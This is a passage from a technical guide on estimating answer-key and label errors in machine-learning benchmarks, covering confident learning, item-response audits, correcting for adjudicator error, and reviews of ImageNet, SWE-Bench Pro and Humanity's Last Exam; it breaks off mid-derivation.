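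**Update the bets.** For each possible share m, ATLAS keeps two imaginary accounts that start at 1. One bets that the true share is higher than m and the other that it is lower. After each review, it multiplies them by:

1 + λ(Z − m) and 1 − λ(Z − m)

The stake, λ, can differ between the accounts. ATLAS sets each stake before the verdict is known and keeps it small enough that the account cannot go below zero.

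**Confidence interval and stopping rule.** ATLAS rejects m once either account reaches 2/α, where α is the allowed chance of error. For 95% confidence the threshold is $40, twice the earlier $20 because there are two accounts. The values of m that haven't been rejected form the interval, and the audit stops when the margin is small enough.

Lin and colleagues ran 100 simulated audits on each of four sets of labels, aiming for a margin of 2 percentage points with 95.5% confidence. The table compares the median number of reviews their method required with the number required by an earlier confidence sequence from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas and by a Wald interval with a fixed sample size.

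| Labels | Number of labels | ATLAS | Waudby-Smith and Ramdas | Wald, fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife photographs | 33,403 | 603 | 4,021 | 1,481 |
| CIFAR-10N (small pictures) | 50,000 | 790 | 4,035 | 1,434 |
| ReImageNet (photographs) | 30,908 | 1,394 | 2,216 | 748 |
| CleanCoNLL (words in news texts) | 301,353 | 281 | 435 | 119 |

On the wildlife photographs, ATLAS needed about 85% fewer reviews than the earlier method. It needed only 814 reviews even when it chose photographs at random, so most of the saving didn't come from choosing which ones to review. On the last two sets, it needed roughly twice as many reviews as the Wald interval, which has no protection against early stopping. The Wald figures are also somewhat optimistic because they use the true variance, which a real auditor wouldn't know. All the methods treat the experts' verdicts as correct.

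Confidence sequences are most useful when there are thousands of disagreements to sample from. With only 300, even a fixed-size sample would need 262 reviews for a margin of 2 points, so the auditor might as well review them all. If that is too much work, an ordinary Wilson interval is valid as long as the auditor chooses the number of reviews in advance and keeps to it.

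## Confident learning and other estimators built on model predictions

Some methods estimate the number of wrong labels from models' predictions, before any expert reviews an item. The best known is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) developed in *Confident Learning* for datasets of images or texts sorted into fixed classes, such as cat and dog. Newer methods compare many models' marks on the same item. Both kinds are good at finding suspicious items, but neither gives a reliable total for a typical language benchmark.

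### How confident learning counts errors

Confident learning needs each item's label and a model's probability for every class. The probabilities must be out-of-sample, meaning that the model did not see the item's label in training. Otherwise the model could memorise a wrong label and predict it with confidence. The usual solution is cross-validation, which splits the dataset into four parts, trains a model on three, predicts the fourth, and repeats until every item has a prediction.

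The method then has six steps:

1. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives the class on items with that label.
2. Guess each item's true class. An item counts as a dog if its dog probability reaches the dog threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, the class with the highest probability wins. If it reaches none, leave the item out.
3. Count the items in a table with a row for each given label and a column for each guessed class. This table is the confident joint.
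4. Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of items with that label.
5. Add up the cells where the label and the guessed class differ. The sum is the estimated number of label errors.
6. Rank the items by normalized margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class. The items with the lowest margins are the most suspicious.

The thresholds allow for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose they are 0.8 for cats and 0.6 for dogs. An image labelled cat with a dog probability of 0.65 counts as a dog. An image labelled dog with a cat probability of 0.7 is left out of the count, even though cat is the model's first choice, because 0.7 is low for this model for images of cats.

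Now take 100 images, 60 labelled cat and 40 labelled dog:

| Given label | Confidently cat | Confidently dog | Left out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 40 | 6 | 14 | 60 |
| Dog | 4 | 30 | 6 | 40 |

The model is confident about 46 of the images labelled cat and takes six of them for dogs. Scaling up each row gives:

dogs labelled cat = 60 × 6 / 46 = 7.8

cats labelled dog = 40 × 4 / 34 = 4.7

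The estimate is therefore about 12.5 label errors in 100 images. The table contains only ten suspected errors. The other 2.5 come from assuming that, within each label, errors are as common among the images left out as among those counted.

The scaled table also shows which mistakes are most common. It implies that 18% of the about 43 true dogs are labelled cat, and 8% of the about 57 true cats are labelled dog.

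### When the count is exact

Confident learning assumes that every item has one true class and that the chance of a wrong label depends only on that class:

P(label i | true class j, this item) = P(label i | true class j)

Every picture of a dog must have the same chance of being labelled cat, whether it is sharp or blurred. The chance can differ between classes, so dogs may often be labelled cat but never aeroplane.

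Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method then finds exactly the wrong labels, apart from rounding in the estimated rates, under three further conditions:

- Each label is more common among items of its own class than among items of any other class.
- No item reaches the thresholds of two classes.
- The model's errors never move a probability to the wrong side of its threshold.

The third condition allows quite inaccurate probabilities. In the paper's example, a picture of a dog is labelled fox. The dog threshold is 0.8 and the ideal dog probability is 0.9, so the method still counts the picture as a dog if the model gives it a dog probability of 0.82. But the ideal probability is the same for every dog, so the model must be able to recognise each item's true class. If it confidently mistakes a correctly labelled dog for a cat, the method counts a label error that doesn't exist.

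To test the method, the team changed labels in CIFAR-10 at random, using a fixed rate for each pair of classes, which guarantees that the method's main assumption holds. Real mistakes are less regular. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, compared ways of ranking suspicious images on both artificial and real errors. They measured how much more common wrong labels were among the 100 most suspicious images than in the whole dataset.

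| Ranking rule | Random changes to CIFAR-10 | Real errors in food photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized margin | 5.0 times | 4.5 times |
| Probability of the given label | 5.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Model's uncertainty, ignoring the label | 0.1 times | 5.4 times |

The last rule was almost useless on the artificial errors but the best of the three on the food photographs. Some real errors are pictures that belong to none of the classes, and these tend to make a model unsure. Results on artificial errors are therefore a poor guide to how well a method will work on real data.

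### Why the letter B is not a class

An auditor could get an estimate from confident learning on a multiple-choice benchmark by treating A, B, C and D as four classes, but the method's assumptions would not hold.

Questions whose right answer is B have nothing in common, unlike cats, which share features, some of which explain why people and models mistake them for other animals. One question may be about chemistry and another about Roman history. Whether the key is wrong depends on the question's difficulty, author and source, which all vary among questions with the same letter. Shuffling the options could change every question's class without making the key any more or less accurate.

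The thresholds also lose most of their purpose. The threshold for B is an average of the model's confidence over easy and hard questions. If the options are in random order, all four letters should have about the same threshold, unless the model is biased towards one. The method then amounts to counting confident disagreements and scaling up the count.

We can see the result on the invented benchmark of 2,000 items, which has 154 wrong keys. Suppose the model is confident on 1,400 of its 1,700 agreements and 100 of its 300 disagreements. If the four rows of the table are alike, we can scale them together:

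estimated wrong keys = 2,000 × 100 / 1,500 = 133

This estimate is fairly close to 154, but only because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. In the earlier example, the model was wrong on 40 of its 100 most confident disagreements, but the method counts all 100 as wrong keys. It also misses the 34 wrong keys among the agreements. A weaker model might be confident on 1,200 agreements and 200 disagreements, which would give an estimate of 286 even though the benchmark would still have 154 wrong keys.

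The scaling step is also a problem because it assumes that the items left out, which are mostly ones the model finds hard, have wrong keys as often as easier items do. But people who write answer keys probably make more mistakes on hard questions.

Free-form answers fit the method even less well. In the question about bags of cookies, the key is 2 and the right answer is 14. If no other item has 14 as its key, there is no class for 14 and so no threshold, and the method can't count this error. The proofs assume the dataset has at least one example of every class. Items that share a key of 2 are as unrelated as those that share the letter B.

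A language model's predictions may also violate the out-of-sample rule. If its training data included the benchmark's answers, the model may repeat a wrong answer from the key with high confidence.

The assumptions are more reasonable for labels with a fixed meaning, such as the yes-or-no labels for factual consistency that Nahum and colleagues reviewed, though even there subtle errors are probably harder to label than obvious ones. The ranking is still useful for multiple choice because the normalized margin compares the options within a single item, so B doesn't have to mean the same thing in every item.

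### The 2021 audit of ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) made the largest early use of confident learning on benchmarks, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They applied it to ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound, then had people check the flagged items.

The checkers were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Five workers saw each item, alongside examples of the given class and of the class the model preferred. Each worker chose the given label, the model's label, both or neither. The team counted an item as an error if fewer than three of the five chose the given label alone. All the crowd work cost $1,623, according to an appendix to the paper.

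| Dataset | Items | Flagged | Checked | Confirmed | Confirmed, % of checked | Errors, % of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 10,000 | 275 | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 458 | 19% | 1.54% |
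| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

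The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, but the rate ranged from 15% to 90%. The team flagged as many items as confident learning estimated to be wrong, so the number of flags is also the method's estimate of the number of errors. On MNIST, the method estimated 100 errors and the workers confirmed 15. An auditor who reported the estimate without human review could be wrong by a large factor.

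QuickDraw was too big to check in full, so the team extrapolated from a random sample of the flagged drawings:

6,825,383 × 1,870 / 2,500 = 5,105,386 errors

The sampling error is small. A 95% Wilson interval for the confirmed share is about 73% to 76%, or 5.0 to 5.2 million errors. But the sample covers only the flagged drawings, and nobody checked the other 43.6 million. Each percentage point of errors among those would add 436,000 to the total.

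The ten error rates average 3.3%. Northcutt and colleagues call this a lower bound because it treats every unflagged label as correct. Whether it is one depends on their definition of an error, which is broad. A correctly labeled image counts as an error if most workers said it also showed the other class. An image also counts as an error if no answer won a majority, as happened with 32 of the 54 confirmed errors on CIFAR-10.

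The audit also compared 34 image-recognition programs on the ImageNet images whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet ranked first on the original labels but 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The team suggests that larger programs learn the systematic mistakes in the labels. If so, their wrong answers on those images are marked correct.

However, the choice of images exaggerates the reversal. ResNet-50 flagged the possible label errors, and the corrected images are those where workers preferred its suggestion to the original label. Programs that resemble ResNet-50 therefore have an advantage on these images.

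### ImageNet's 5.8% and 11.1%

The audit found errors in 5.8% of ImageNet's labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports a later relabelling of every image and puts the share at about 12%. Guo calculated 11.1% from the same relabelling, a lower figure mainly because it leaves out images with an uncertain annotation.

The two studies define an error differently. The 2021 audit's 2,916 errors include 597 images that show both the given class and another one, which Guo would count as correct because the named object is in the picture. Excluding these lowers the audit's error rate to 4.6%, and also excluding the 598 images on which the workers reached no majority lowers it to 3.4%. With these more similar definitions, the audit found less than half as many errors as the full relabelling. Many of the errors it missed were probably among the 44,560 images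 that the method didn't flag.

Confident learning's own estimate for ImageNet was 5,440 errors, or 10.9%, which is close to 11.1%. The match is weak evidence for the method, because the workers rejected 2,524 of the 5,440 flags. The total is about right because the false alarms roughly offset the errors the method missed.

### Items that better models fail more often

Another group of methods needs only a table showing which models were marked right on each item, not probabilities. These methods suit language benchmarks better because they don't require answers to belong to classes.

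Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that average contains everything the marks can tell us about a model's ability, each mark must follow the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

P(model i is marked right on item j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − z_j))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the item's difficulty. A more able model always has a better chance of being marked correct, so marks on any two items should be positively correlated across models. Marks on each item should also be positively correlated with total scores. An item with low or negative correlations is suspicious.

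A wrong key produces this pattern when strong models give the right answer and are marked wrong, while some weaker models make the same mistake as the key. A badly written question can also produce it. One item in AIR-Bench, a safety test, used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that missed the slang and wrote about an actual bird did better. The pattern can also reveal marking faults, as on a GSM8K item whose marker rejected "$7.00".

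Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks, each with marks from 40 to 91 models. Reviewers, mostly with expert knowledge of the subject, examined the 50 most suspicious items on each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 items (84%) had real faults. On GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 faulty questions that Vendrow and colleagues' earlier cleaning had missed.

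Correlations can also be negative when nothing is wrong with the item. If an item tests a skill that the rest of the benchmark doesn't, the models with the highest total scores may not be the best at it. The results also depend on having many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations.

### The item-response audit

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Sander Land and Daniel Bikel, 2026) uses a more flexible curve for each item:

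P(model i matches the key on item j) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ_i − b))

Each item has its own a, b, c and d. The difficulty is b, and the slope, a, is how steeply the curve changes with ability. The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, which is about 25% if it guesses among four options. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely strong model matches the key, which should be close to 100% on a sound item.

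For each item, Land and Bikel fit the curve once with the ceiling fixed at 100%, so that stronger models match the key more often, and once with it fixed at zero, so that they match it less often. The audit flags an item if the second curve fits the marks better, and ranks the items by how much better it fits.

Most of the benchmarks in the audit test whether a model can pick the better of several responses, and the rest are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. The audit flagged 874 of the 19,164 items it could fit. The 95% precision reported earlier for the top 200 is based on GPT-5.4's judgments of the labels, made using other models' arguments for and against each one. That figure excludes items where both responses were acceptable.

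The ranking gets worse with fewer models. Precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

A falling curve shows that stronger models agree with the key less often, but they may all be making the same mistake. The audit flagged six of 165 items from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked, and Land and Bikel treat all six keys as correct. On such questions, weak models choose almost at random while stronger ones converge on a plausible wrong option. A wrong key would produce the same pattern of marks, so someone who knows the subject has to decide whether the key is correct.

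These methods miss items that every model fails, because such items show no difference between strong and weak models and their correlations are undefined. The audit removed 27 of these items before fitting its curves. Land and Bikel inspected them by hand and judged 22 labels wrong and the other five a matter of taste. If the panel contained only Yue and Vance's 12 models, these methods would also miss the 69 MMLU questions on which all 12 gave the same non-key answer. Auditors should separately review items that every model fails.

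### Why a precise list does not give a total

Finding 42 faulty items among the top 50 shows that a benchmark has at least 42, but not whether the remaining items contain five more or 500. As with screens, the precision measured on the flagged items doesn't apply to the rest.

A short list of top-ranked questions can miss many invalid ones. Truong and colleagues tested their rankings on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which are invalid according to Vendrow and colleagues' annotations. Even a perfect ranking would place only 50 of the 88 (57%) in its top 50. The actual rankings had many near the top, but the share of invalid questions then dropped quickly, and no single method found them all.

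The item-response audit provides enough figures to follow precision down the whole list. These counts include items where both responses were acceptable:

| Position in the ranking | Items | Wrong or a matter of taste | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the flagged items | 437 | 405 | 93% |
| Second half of the flagged items | 437 | 303 | 69% |
| Not flagged | 18,290 | about 550 | 3% |

The unflagged items have a very low error rate, but there are so many of them that they contain over two-fifths of all the faults. Each percentage point in the last row represents 183 items, so a small mistake in estimating that rate changes the total a lot. We know the rate here only because GPT-5.4 also judged the unflagged items, and its mistakes could easily account for a point or two.

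The total would also count faulty items rather than false failures, and some faults raise a model's score. One model in the audit, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, chose the benchmark's answer on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may overlap with the benchmarks. Correcting the labels would probably lower its score.

An auditor who wants to estimate the total number of errors can still use these rankings to form strata, as with model confidence, and send experts a random sample from each. The unflagged items need to be sampled too. If the goal is to estimate how many of a model's correct answers were marked wrong, the strata should contain only that model's disagreements with the answer key.

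## Errors made by the adjudicators

The estimates and intervals so far assume that the experts' verdicts are correct. Experts also make mistakes, especially on questions so hard that a strong model gets them wrong. Auditors can measure an adjudicator's error rates and correct for them, as they would with a medical test.

### Sensitivity and specificity

An adjudicator's sensitivity is the share of false failures they recognise as correct. Their specificity is the share of true failures they confirm as incorrect.

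Suppose an adjudicator reviews all 300 disagreements in the invented benchmark and correctly judges 90% of the correct responses and 90% of the incorrect ones. They recognise 81 of the 90 false failures, but also accept 21 of the 210 incorrect responses. They therefore report 102 false failures, or 34% of the disagreements, when the true share is 30%.

The count is too high because there are more incorrect responses than correct ones to misjudge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the point at which the two kinds of mistake cancel out:

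(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

Here, the adjudicator's count tends to be too high if the true share is below 50% and too low if it is above 50%. Lee and colleagues wrote about AI judges, but the same arithmetic applies to people.

### Correcting an observed rate of 30%

The observed share of false failures includes the real ones that the adjudicator recognised and the incorrect responses that they accepted:

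observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier sample, experts found 27 false failures in 90 reviews, or 30%. If their sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the corrected share is:

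(0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.80 = 25%

The same 30% can mean very different things with other error rates:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 90% | 90% | 25% |
| 80% | 95% | 33% |
| 70% | 100% | 43% |
| 90% | 75% | 8% |
| 90% | 65% | −9% |

The last result is impossible. An adjudicator with those error rates would report about 35% false failures even if there were none, so an observed 30% suggests that the assumed specificity is too low. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, advise leaving out such combinations when trying a range of plausible error rates.

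*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If an adjudicator accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often, the denominator is zero and the verdicts contain no information about the true share.

### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

Auditors usually estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of control items whose true status they know. Edwards and colleagues give a variance that includes this uncertainty. With n reviews, m known false failures and r known true failures among the controls, it is:

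variance = [observed(1 − observed) / n + true² × Se(1 − Se) / m + (1 − true)² × Sp(1 − Sp) / r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity, and "true" is the corrected share. The table applies the formula to 27 false failures in 90 reviews, with 90% sensitivity and specificity. It leaves out the finite-population correction.

| How well the auditor knows the error rates | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
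|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes no mistakes | 30% | 4.8 points | 21% to 39% |
| Knows both rates exactly | 25% | 6.0 points | 13% to 37% |
| 100 controls of each kind | 25% | 6.7 points | 12% to 38% |
| 30 controls of each kind | 25% | 8.1 points | 9% to 41% |
| 10 controls of each kind | 25% | 11.2 points | 3% to 47% |

Most of the extra uncertainty comes from specificity, because most of the disagreements are true failures. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the controls unequally. In this example, their rule would make about 42 of the 60 controls true failures and lower the standard error from 8.1 to 7.8 points.

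The Rogan-Gladen intervals in the table rely on a normal approximation, like the Wald interval, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that they perform poorly. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. With 30 controls of each kind, the adjusted interval is 6% to 40%.

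A small set of controls can leave a corrected rate very uncertain, as a medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. In a separate study, the test had correctly cleared 31 of 32 women without HIV, a specificity of 97%. Corrected for the test's errors, the rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so nearly all the positive results could have been mistakes.

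### Seeing an answer first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 online workers who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some workers saw labels suggested by an AI model. They often adopted the suggestions and felt more confident than workers who saw none, but were no faster. AI models scored higher on the same kind of labelling when the resulting labels were used as the answer key.

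The tasks were subjective and the workers were not experts, so the effect may be smaller for a physicist checking a calculation. But a disagreement review can be circular in the same way, because experts who read the model's solution first and find it persuasive may accept it even when it is wrong.

Suppose 25% of the disagreements are false failures. Experts with 90% sensitivity and specificity would report 30%. If reading the model's argument first raises their sensitivity to 95% but lowers their specificity to 80%, they would report 39%. Seeing the key first could have the opposite effect.

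Existing labels can bias AI judges as well as experts. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges by showing them existing labels along with the material to assess. On a set of company data with human-checked answers, seeing the labels stopped the judges from making 48% of the corrections they would otherwise have made, and led them to change 10% of their correct judgments to the wrong label they had been shown. A warning to disregard the labels did not reduce the overall effect.

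### Blind solving, controls and double review

The most direct protection is to have experts solve the item before they see the key or the model's answer, as Nahum and colleagues did. The auditor can then show them both answers in random order, without saying which is which.

Blind solving takes longer, and an expert who works alone may miss something that the key's author knew. As a compromise, the auditor can record the expert's blind verdict, show the expert the arguments for both answers, and then record a final verdict. If most changes favour the model, the auditor can check whether the experts found real mistakes in their own work or were simply persuaded.

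Controls, which are items whose answers are already known, measure how often adjudicators are wrong. Guo hid 30 of them among the 450 images given to one volunteer, who judged whether each label was correct. The volunteer reached a verdict on 29 of the 30, accepting all 15 correct labels but also 4 of the 14 wrong ones. On images from ImageNet-Hard that did not come from ImageNet, the volunteer judged 41% of the labels wrong. Correcting for the missed errors raises this to 57%, but with so few controls the interval runs from 40% to 90%.

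The controls were images on which two earlier relabellings agreed, so they were probably easier than average, and the volunteer may have missed errors even more often on other images. Guo also repeated some images. The volunteer reached a decision both times on 12 of them and gave the same answer each time, so an adjudicator can be consistent and still miss many errors.

Double review catches mistakes that only one expert makes. If each expert is right 90% of the time and a third settles any disagreement, the final verdict is right 97% of the time. This assumes the experts' mistakes are unrelated, but a misleading question or a common misconception can lead all three to the same wrong verdict.

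High agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), adjudicators looked for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Pairs of medical experts agreed on 81% of the passages they both reviewed, and pairs of fact-checkers on 67%. But the experts reported an error in 89% of their verdicts, and two people reporting errors at random at that rate would agree about 80% of the time.

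### Items the experts can't decide

Experts who must mark each answer right or wrong will sometimes guess. An "undecidable" option avoids this, but the auditor then has to decide how to count the undecided items. Another expert might be able to settle these items, so they aren't necessarily defective.

Suppose the 90 reviews produce 27 false failures, 51 true failures and 12 undecidable cases. Dropping the undecidable cases gives 27 / 78, or 35%, which assumes that they resemble the others. The auditor can instead report both extremes:

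- If none of the 12 is a false failure, the share is 27 / 90, or 30%.
- If all 12 are, the share is 39 / 90, or 43%.

These limits can be very wide even though they don't include sampling error or mistakes in the other 78 verdicts. Guo's volunteer marked 60 of 200 ImageNet-A images as unclear and judged 10% of the rest wrongly labelled. The share of all 200 images that are wrongly labelled is then 7% if none of the unclear ones are, and 37% if they all are.

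### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, published in July 2026, shows how much two reviews of the same items can differ. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as potentially broken. OpenAI then had those 286 reviewed in two ways.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times by running the tests, inspecting the surrounding code and studying how models had failed. A researcher then read the summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task and escalated disagreements and low-confidence cases for further review.

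| Review | Judged broken | Share of flagged tasks | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 70% | 27.4% |
| Software engineers | 249 | 87% | 34.1% |

OpenAI's overall estimate of about 30% lies between the engineers' result and that of the agent-assisted review. If the engineers were always right, the agent-assisted review missed at least 49 of 249 broken tasks, so its sensitivity was at most 80%. If the agent-assisted review was always right, the engineers wrongly marked at least 49 of 86 sound tasks as broken, so their specificity was at most 43%. The totals don't show which case is closer to the truth.

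The engineers formed an initial judgment from the problem statement, the tests and the original programmers' solution before using the automated analysis or the record of a model's attempt. This order limits anchoring on the automated analysis, but the engineers could still consult it before assigning their labels. Publishing their initial judgments too would show how often the analysis changed their minds.

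Every task they reviewed had already been flagged, which could also have led them to expect a fault. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have tested this and given an estimate of how many broken tasks the filter missed. OpenAI reports no check of the 445 unflagged tasks. If 5% of them were broken, that would add about 22 to either total.

Both totals count broken tasks rather than false failures, and they include tasks whose tests are too lenient. The engineers judged lenient tests to be the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review, and this gap accounts for much of the difference between the two reviews.

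### Humanity's Last Exam and the standard of proof

Published estimates of the share of faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam range from about 15% to well over 40%. They cover different subjects and differ in how much evidence it takes to call a question faulty.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, examined the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% (± 3.7 points) of them. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the figure came from human review and AI-backed analysis.

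FutureHouse describes the 3.7 points as a 95% margin, but that seems too narrow. A simple random sample would need about 580 questions for that margin, and the benchmark has only about 450 in these subjects. The margin could be right if FutureHouse corrected for sampling a large share of a small set. If the 3.7 points are one standard error instead, the 95% interval is about 22% to 36%.

The benchmark's organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, replied with their own checks, which they describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). To check the whole benchmark, they had students from leading American universities fully solve samples of 200 questions. The students, organisers and question authors discussed suspected errors until they agreed. The final estimate was that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers.

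A separate review by several experts estimated that about 18% of biology, chemistry and health questions were faulty. Counting a question as faulty if even one expert objected raised the estimate to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. The organisers argue that one reviewer may not know of an old paper or a laboratory result that supports the answer.

More reviewers also mean more chances for a mistaken objection. If three experts each independently object to 5% of sound questions, at least one will object to about 14% of them. Requiring a consensus avoids most of these mistakes, but it may leave some wrong answers in the key, particularly when the question's author takes part in the discussion.

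Zhai and colleagues set the burden of proof the other way round in HLE-Verified. A question counted as verified only if reviewers found no problem with its wording or answer and no serious risk of ambiguity. The reviewers could also see how AI models had answered. They sorted the 2,500 questions into three groups:

- **Verified:** 668 questions (27%) that they kept unchanged.
- **Revised:** 1,143 questions (46%) that they corrected and checked again.
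- **Uncertain:** 689 questions (28%) that they could not settle with the expertise and evidence available.

Fewer than 73% of the answers are faulty, because the revised group includes questions where only the explanation needed fixing, which doesn't affect a model's score. About half the answers outside the verified group were valid. The uncertain group is large partly because the team repaired only questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it could check corrections reliably.

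The models' scores give a rough idea of how many revisions affected marking. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the text questions whose wording or answer changed, and about 10 points on the text questions overall. If its performance on the unchanged questions stayed the same, about 26% of the text questions were changed. The same calculation gives a similar figure for most of the other models.

| Review | Questions | When a question counts against the benchmark | Share |
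|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | All subjects | Consensus that the answer is disputed | 15% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Peer review by several experts | 18% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert objects | 25% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only biology and chemistry | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| HLE-Verified | All subjects | Reviewers revised any part | 46% |
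| HLE-Verified | All subjects | Reviewers revised it or could not settle it | 73% |

When adjudicators require stronger proof of a fault, their sensitivity usually falls and their specificity rises. How much proof they should require depends on the purpose. A team that wants a clean benchmark can accept losing some sound questions, but an auditor who counts those questions as faulty will overstate the error rate.

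### Error rates measured on other items

Controls often come from a different set of items than the one under review. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works if the controls contain a different share of correct responses. An auditor can therefore use equal numbers of false and true failures as controls. But the adjudicator's sensitivity and specificity must be the same on both sets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and had to assume the same rates for 65,704 pairs.

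Guo tested this assumption with two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which looked for wrong labels in images. A label counted as wrong only if both judges rejected it. Their recall (sensitivity), the share of wrong labels they found, ranged from 0.40 to 0.72 across four sets of ImageNet images.

The judges rejected 17% of the labels in a sample of ImageNet images from ImageNet-Hard, where people had found 32.4% of the labels to be wrong. Guo corrected the 17% figure using the judges' error rates from each of the four sets. The false-alarm rates below come from Guo's published counts.

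| Images used to measure the error rates | Recall | Correct labels rejected | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet images | 0.47 | 3% | 32.4% |
| Images that eight programs all failed | 0.66 | 14% | 5.8% |
| Images chosen by ImageNet-Hard's rule | 0.72 | 8% | 14.1% |
| The ImageNet-Hard sample itself | 0.40 | 6% | 32.5% |

The judges found more of the wrong labels on the images that all eight programs failed, but they also rejected 14% of the correct labels. Applying that false-alarm rate to the new sample would suggest that most of the 17% of labels they rejected there were correct. The estimate from random images is accurate partly by luck, since the judges' two error rates on those images differ somewhat from their rates on the new sample.

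The judges did worse on ImageNet-A. They found only one of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer identified there, a recall of 0.07, compared with 0.68 on the screened ImageNet images. Guo had required a recall of at least 0.50 before using them. The judges rejected 4% of ImageNet-A's labels overall, and the four corrections lowered this to between 0% and 3%, compared with the volunteer's 10%. People had already selected clear pictures for ImageNet-A, which may have removed the errors that are easiest to spot.

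An adjudicator's error rates on one set of items may not apply to another, even when the task and instructions are the same. The rates can also depend on the model under review. A stronger model may give more convincing wrong answers, which would lower the adjudicator's specificity.

Auditors can avoid relying on outside controls by rechecking a random sample of their own verdicts. Suppose a panel of experts rechecks 15 of the 27 reported false failures and confirms 12, or 80%. It also rechecks 20 of the 63 reported true failures and overturns one, or 5%. The corrected estimate is:

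(27 × 0.80 + 63 × 0.05) / 90 = 27.5%

This approach uses error rates from the same items, model and reviewers. It still depends on the panel being right, so the panel should solve the items without seeing the earlier verdicts.

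## Errors hidden where the model and the key agree

Rechecking the experts' verdicts corrects their mistakes, but only on the answers they review. A disagreement review covers only answers marked wrong, so false passes, which are incorrect answers marked right, stay in the score however good the experts are.

### Why the review can only raise the score

When an expert reviews a response marked wrong, they can confirm the mark, which leaves the score unchanged, or accept the response, which adds one correct answer. Reviewing only these responses can't lower the score, because any wrong answers that were marked correct are among the responses that agree with the key.

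In the invented benchmark, perfect experts would find 90 false failures among the 300 disagreements. Adding these to the 1,700 agreements gives a reviewed score of 89.5%. The model's true accuracy is 87.8%. As before, N is the number of items, D the disagreements, F the false failures and P the false passes:

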